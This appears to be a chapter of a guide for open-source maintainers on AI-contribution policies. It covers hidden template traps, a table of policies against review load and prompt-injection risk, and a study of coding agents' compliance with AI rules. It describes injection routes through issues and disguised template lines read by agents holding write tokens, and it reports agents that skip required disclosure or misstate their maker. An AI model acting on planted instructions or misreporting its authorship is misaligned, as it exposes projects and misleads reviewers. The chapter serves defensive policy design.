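The last weakness is the most serious for a project that runs its own agents. Its maintainers are trying to make hidden text from outsiders stand out, but each trap adds hidden text to the same pull requests. An attacker could disguise an instruction as another line of the template, and a filter that doesn't check for the template's exact wording would let it through.

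A visible request serves most of the same purpose as a hidden trap. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, has a bot that invites human contributors who have tested a change to include a screenshot or video. An agent could fake these too, but the request gives the reviewer something useful to look at and doesn't depend on going unnoticed. No study has measured how many careless submissions traps catch, or how many honest contributors they catch by mistake.

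### Comparing the policies on both aims

| Policy | Effect on review load | Effect on injection risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-generated code | Gives maintainers a quick reason to close a pull request, if they can recognise generated code | None |
| Disclosure and human involvement | Helps reviewers decide what to check | None |
| Permission for newcomers' large changes | Fewer long reviews | Almost none |
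| Cap on open pull requests | Fewer submissions from prolific accounts | Almost none |
| Pull requests for collaborators only | No outside pull requests to review | Closes one route, leaves issues and comments |
| Issues for collaborators only | Fewer reports to sort, including useful ones | Closes the route most attackers in the census used, leaves comments |
| Vouching | Fewer submissions from strangers | Large, if the agent's workflow checks it first |
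| Hidden traps | Exposes some careless submissions | None, or slightly worse |
| Limits on who may start an agent | None directly, and maintainers lose some automatic help | Large |

The policies that depend on a contributor's honesty have no effect on injection risk, because an attacker who plants instructions for an agent has already decided to break the rules. The technical limits apply to attackers too, but most of them restrict how much a stranger can submit, and a single issue is enough for an attack.

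A project can control what happens to strangers' text by limiting who may start an agent, while still letting strangers contribute. This limit is independent of the project's contribution policy. A project can accept issues from everyone and let only maintainers run an agent on them, though the agent still reads whatever strangers wrote there. A project that bans AI-generated code can still be exposed if its triage agent reads every issue and has access to a write token.

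### Whether agents follow the rules

An agent can break a policy without its user intending to, if neither has read it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested how often this happens. The study asked four coding agents to fix 106 issues from 49 repositories that have rules about AI. Each agent worked in a private copy of the project and produced commits and a pull request description. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

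In one condition the agent had only the project's own files. In another, the researchers copied the relevant rule into `AGENTS.md`. In a third, they let the agent finish, then told it which rule it had broken and asked it to correct the submission. The table gives the range across the four agents.

| Rule | Followed unaided | Followed with the rule in `AGENTS.md` | Followed after one correction |
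|---|---|---|---|
| Don't contribute, because the project bans AI | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a particular step to a person | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%), not counting cases where the software had loaded the rule for them. Even a carefully written `AI_POLICY.md` is therefore likely to go unread unless the user opens it.

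Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents never refused banned work under any condition, but their results are slightly better than that. GPT-5.5 declined 3 of 30 tasks when the ban was in its context, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew 7 of 30 contributions after a correction. With about 30 runs per agent, even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%. The figures for how often agents left a step to a person are even less certain, because they come from nine or ten runs each.

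Maintainers probably shouldn't count on agents to obey a ban, though it is reasonable to want them to. An agent that obeys a ban has to put text in a repository above the wishes of its user, and vendors who defend against prompt injection are teaching models to do the opposite. An attacker could also more easily obstruct a model that drops its user's task because of instructions in a file.

Requiring disclosure is more promising. Maintainers can put the rule in `AGENTS.md` as well as in the guidelines for people, since doing so raised disclosure for three of the four agents. They can also have a script return pull requests that lack the statement, since a single correction helped all four. But a correction doesn't ensure that the statement is true, and GPT-5.3-Codex often named the wrong company as its maker.

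Projects also differ in what they tell their own agents about crediting an AI. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` files, found that among projects with rules for commit messages, 7.4% forbid the agent to credit an AI and 3.5% require it. Some of those that forbid it may only want a tidy history, but the bans still mean that a missing credit doesn't show that a person wrote the code.

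### Whether the policies work

Maintainers enforce their policies. In the slop study, a breach of the project's AI policy was the most common stated reason for flagging or closing a pull request. Some of the enforced rules are specific. Transformers refuses generated code in a first contribution, and typescript-eslint, a code checker, permits generated code but requires a person to write the description.

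The fact that a project enforces a policy doesn't show that the policy reduces bad submissions. No study has compared a project's review load before and after it adopted a ban, a disclosure rule or vouching. For caps on pull requests, the available evidence is testimony that GitHub published about its own feature. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an agent project, said the limit had made the team want to review pull requests again. That has some value, since tired reviewers are part of the problem, but GitHub doesn't say how many pull requests the caps prevented or how many of those were good.

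Maintainers seem to be working out their contribution policies by trial and error. Of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and about half had already changed at least once.

### What restrictions cost

Future maintainers start out as strangers to a project, so any rule that restricts strangers also restricts them. GitHub says it made its controls optional because restrictions can affect well-meaning first-time contributors the most. Before pull requests existed, people sent changes to mailing lists and had to learn each project's customs first. That effort filtered out careless work, but it also kept out people who would have been useful.

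Restricting who can open issues may do even more harm. Chiang notes that people who don't write code report problems mainly through issues. Maintainers who accept issues only from collaborators will learn of a bug later, or from fewer of the affected users.

Suspicion also harms honest contributors. Codeberg reports that people who analysed a problem themselves are now accused of using a model. A strict ban makes such accusations more serious, because the maintainer has to judge from style whether someone is lying.

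Accepting contributions from anyone can be manageable if automated checks come first. curl has kept pull requests open to everyone, and according to Chiang they haven't been a problem, because no person needs to review one until it passes about 200 automated tests. Such tests add no injection risk as long as they run without secrets. But few small projects have a test suite like curl's, and passing tests doesn't show that anyone wants the change.

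Chiang also proposes that outsiders share the reviewing, for example by writing tests that reproduce a bug, and that projects credit them for it. This could add review capacity instead of only reducing the demand for review. A project that tries this should still leave final approval to someone it trusts, because an attacker can post a favourable review from a second account, as in the British test.

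### A policy for the calendar library

The calendar library's maintainers let anyone open an issue, because most first bug reports arrive there and their triage agent can only choose a label. They require pull request contributors to disclose AI use and be able to explain the change. This rule appears in the visible template and in `AGENTS.md`. Newcomers need permission before starting a large feature. The maintainers also note in the policy that only they can start the review agent, so that contributors know why no automatic review appears.

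Whether the maintainers need a cap on pull requests per contributor depends on who sends the 15 or so outside pull requests they get each week. A cap of two each would help immediately if three people send most of them, but it would change nothing if 15 people send one each.

Nobody has measured these policies elsewhere, so the maintainers record the hours they spend on outside pull requests and the number of first-time contributors whose work they merge, for two months before the change and two months after. If the hours fall only because newcomers have stopped contributing, they can drop the permission rule first.
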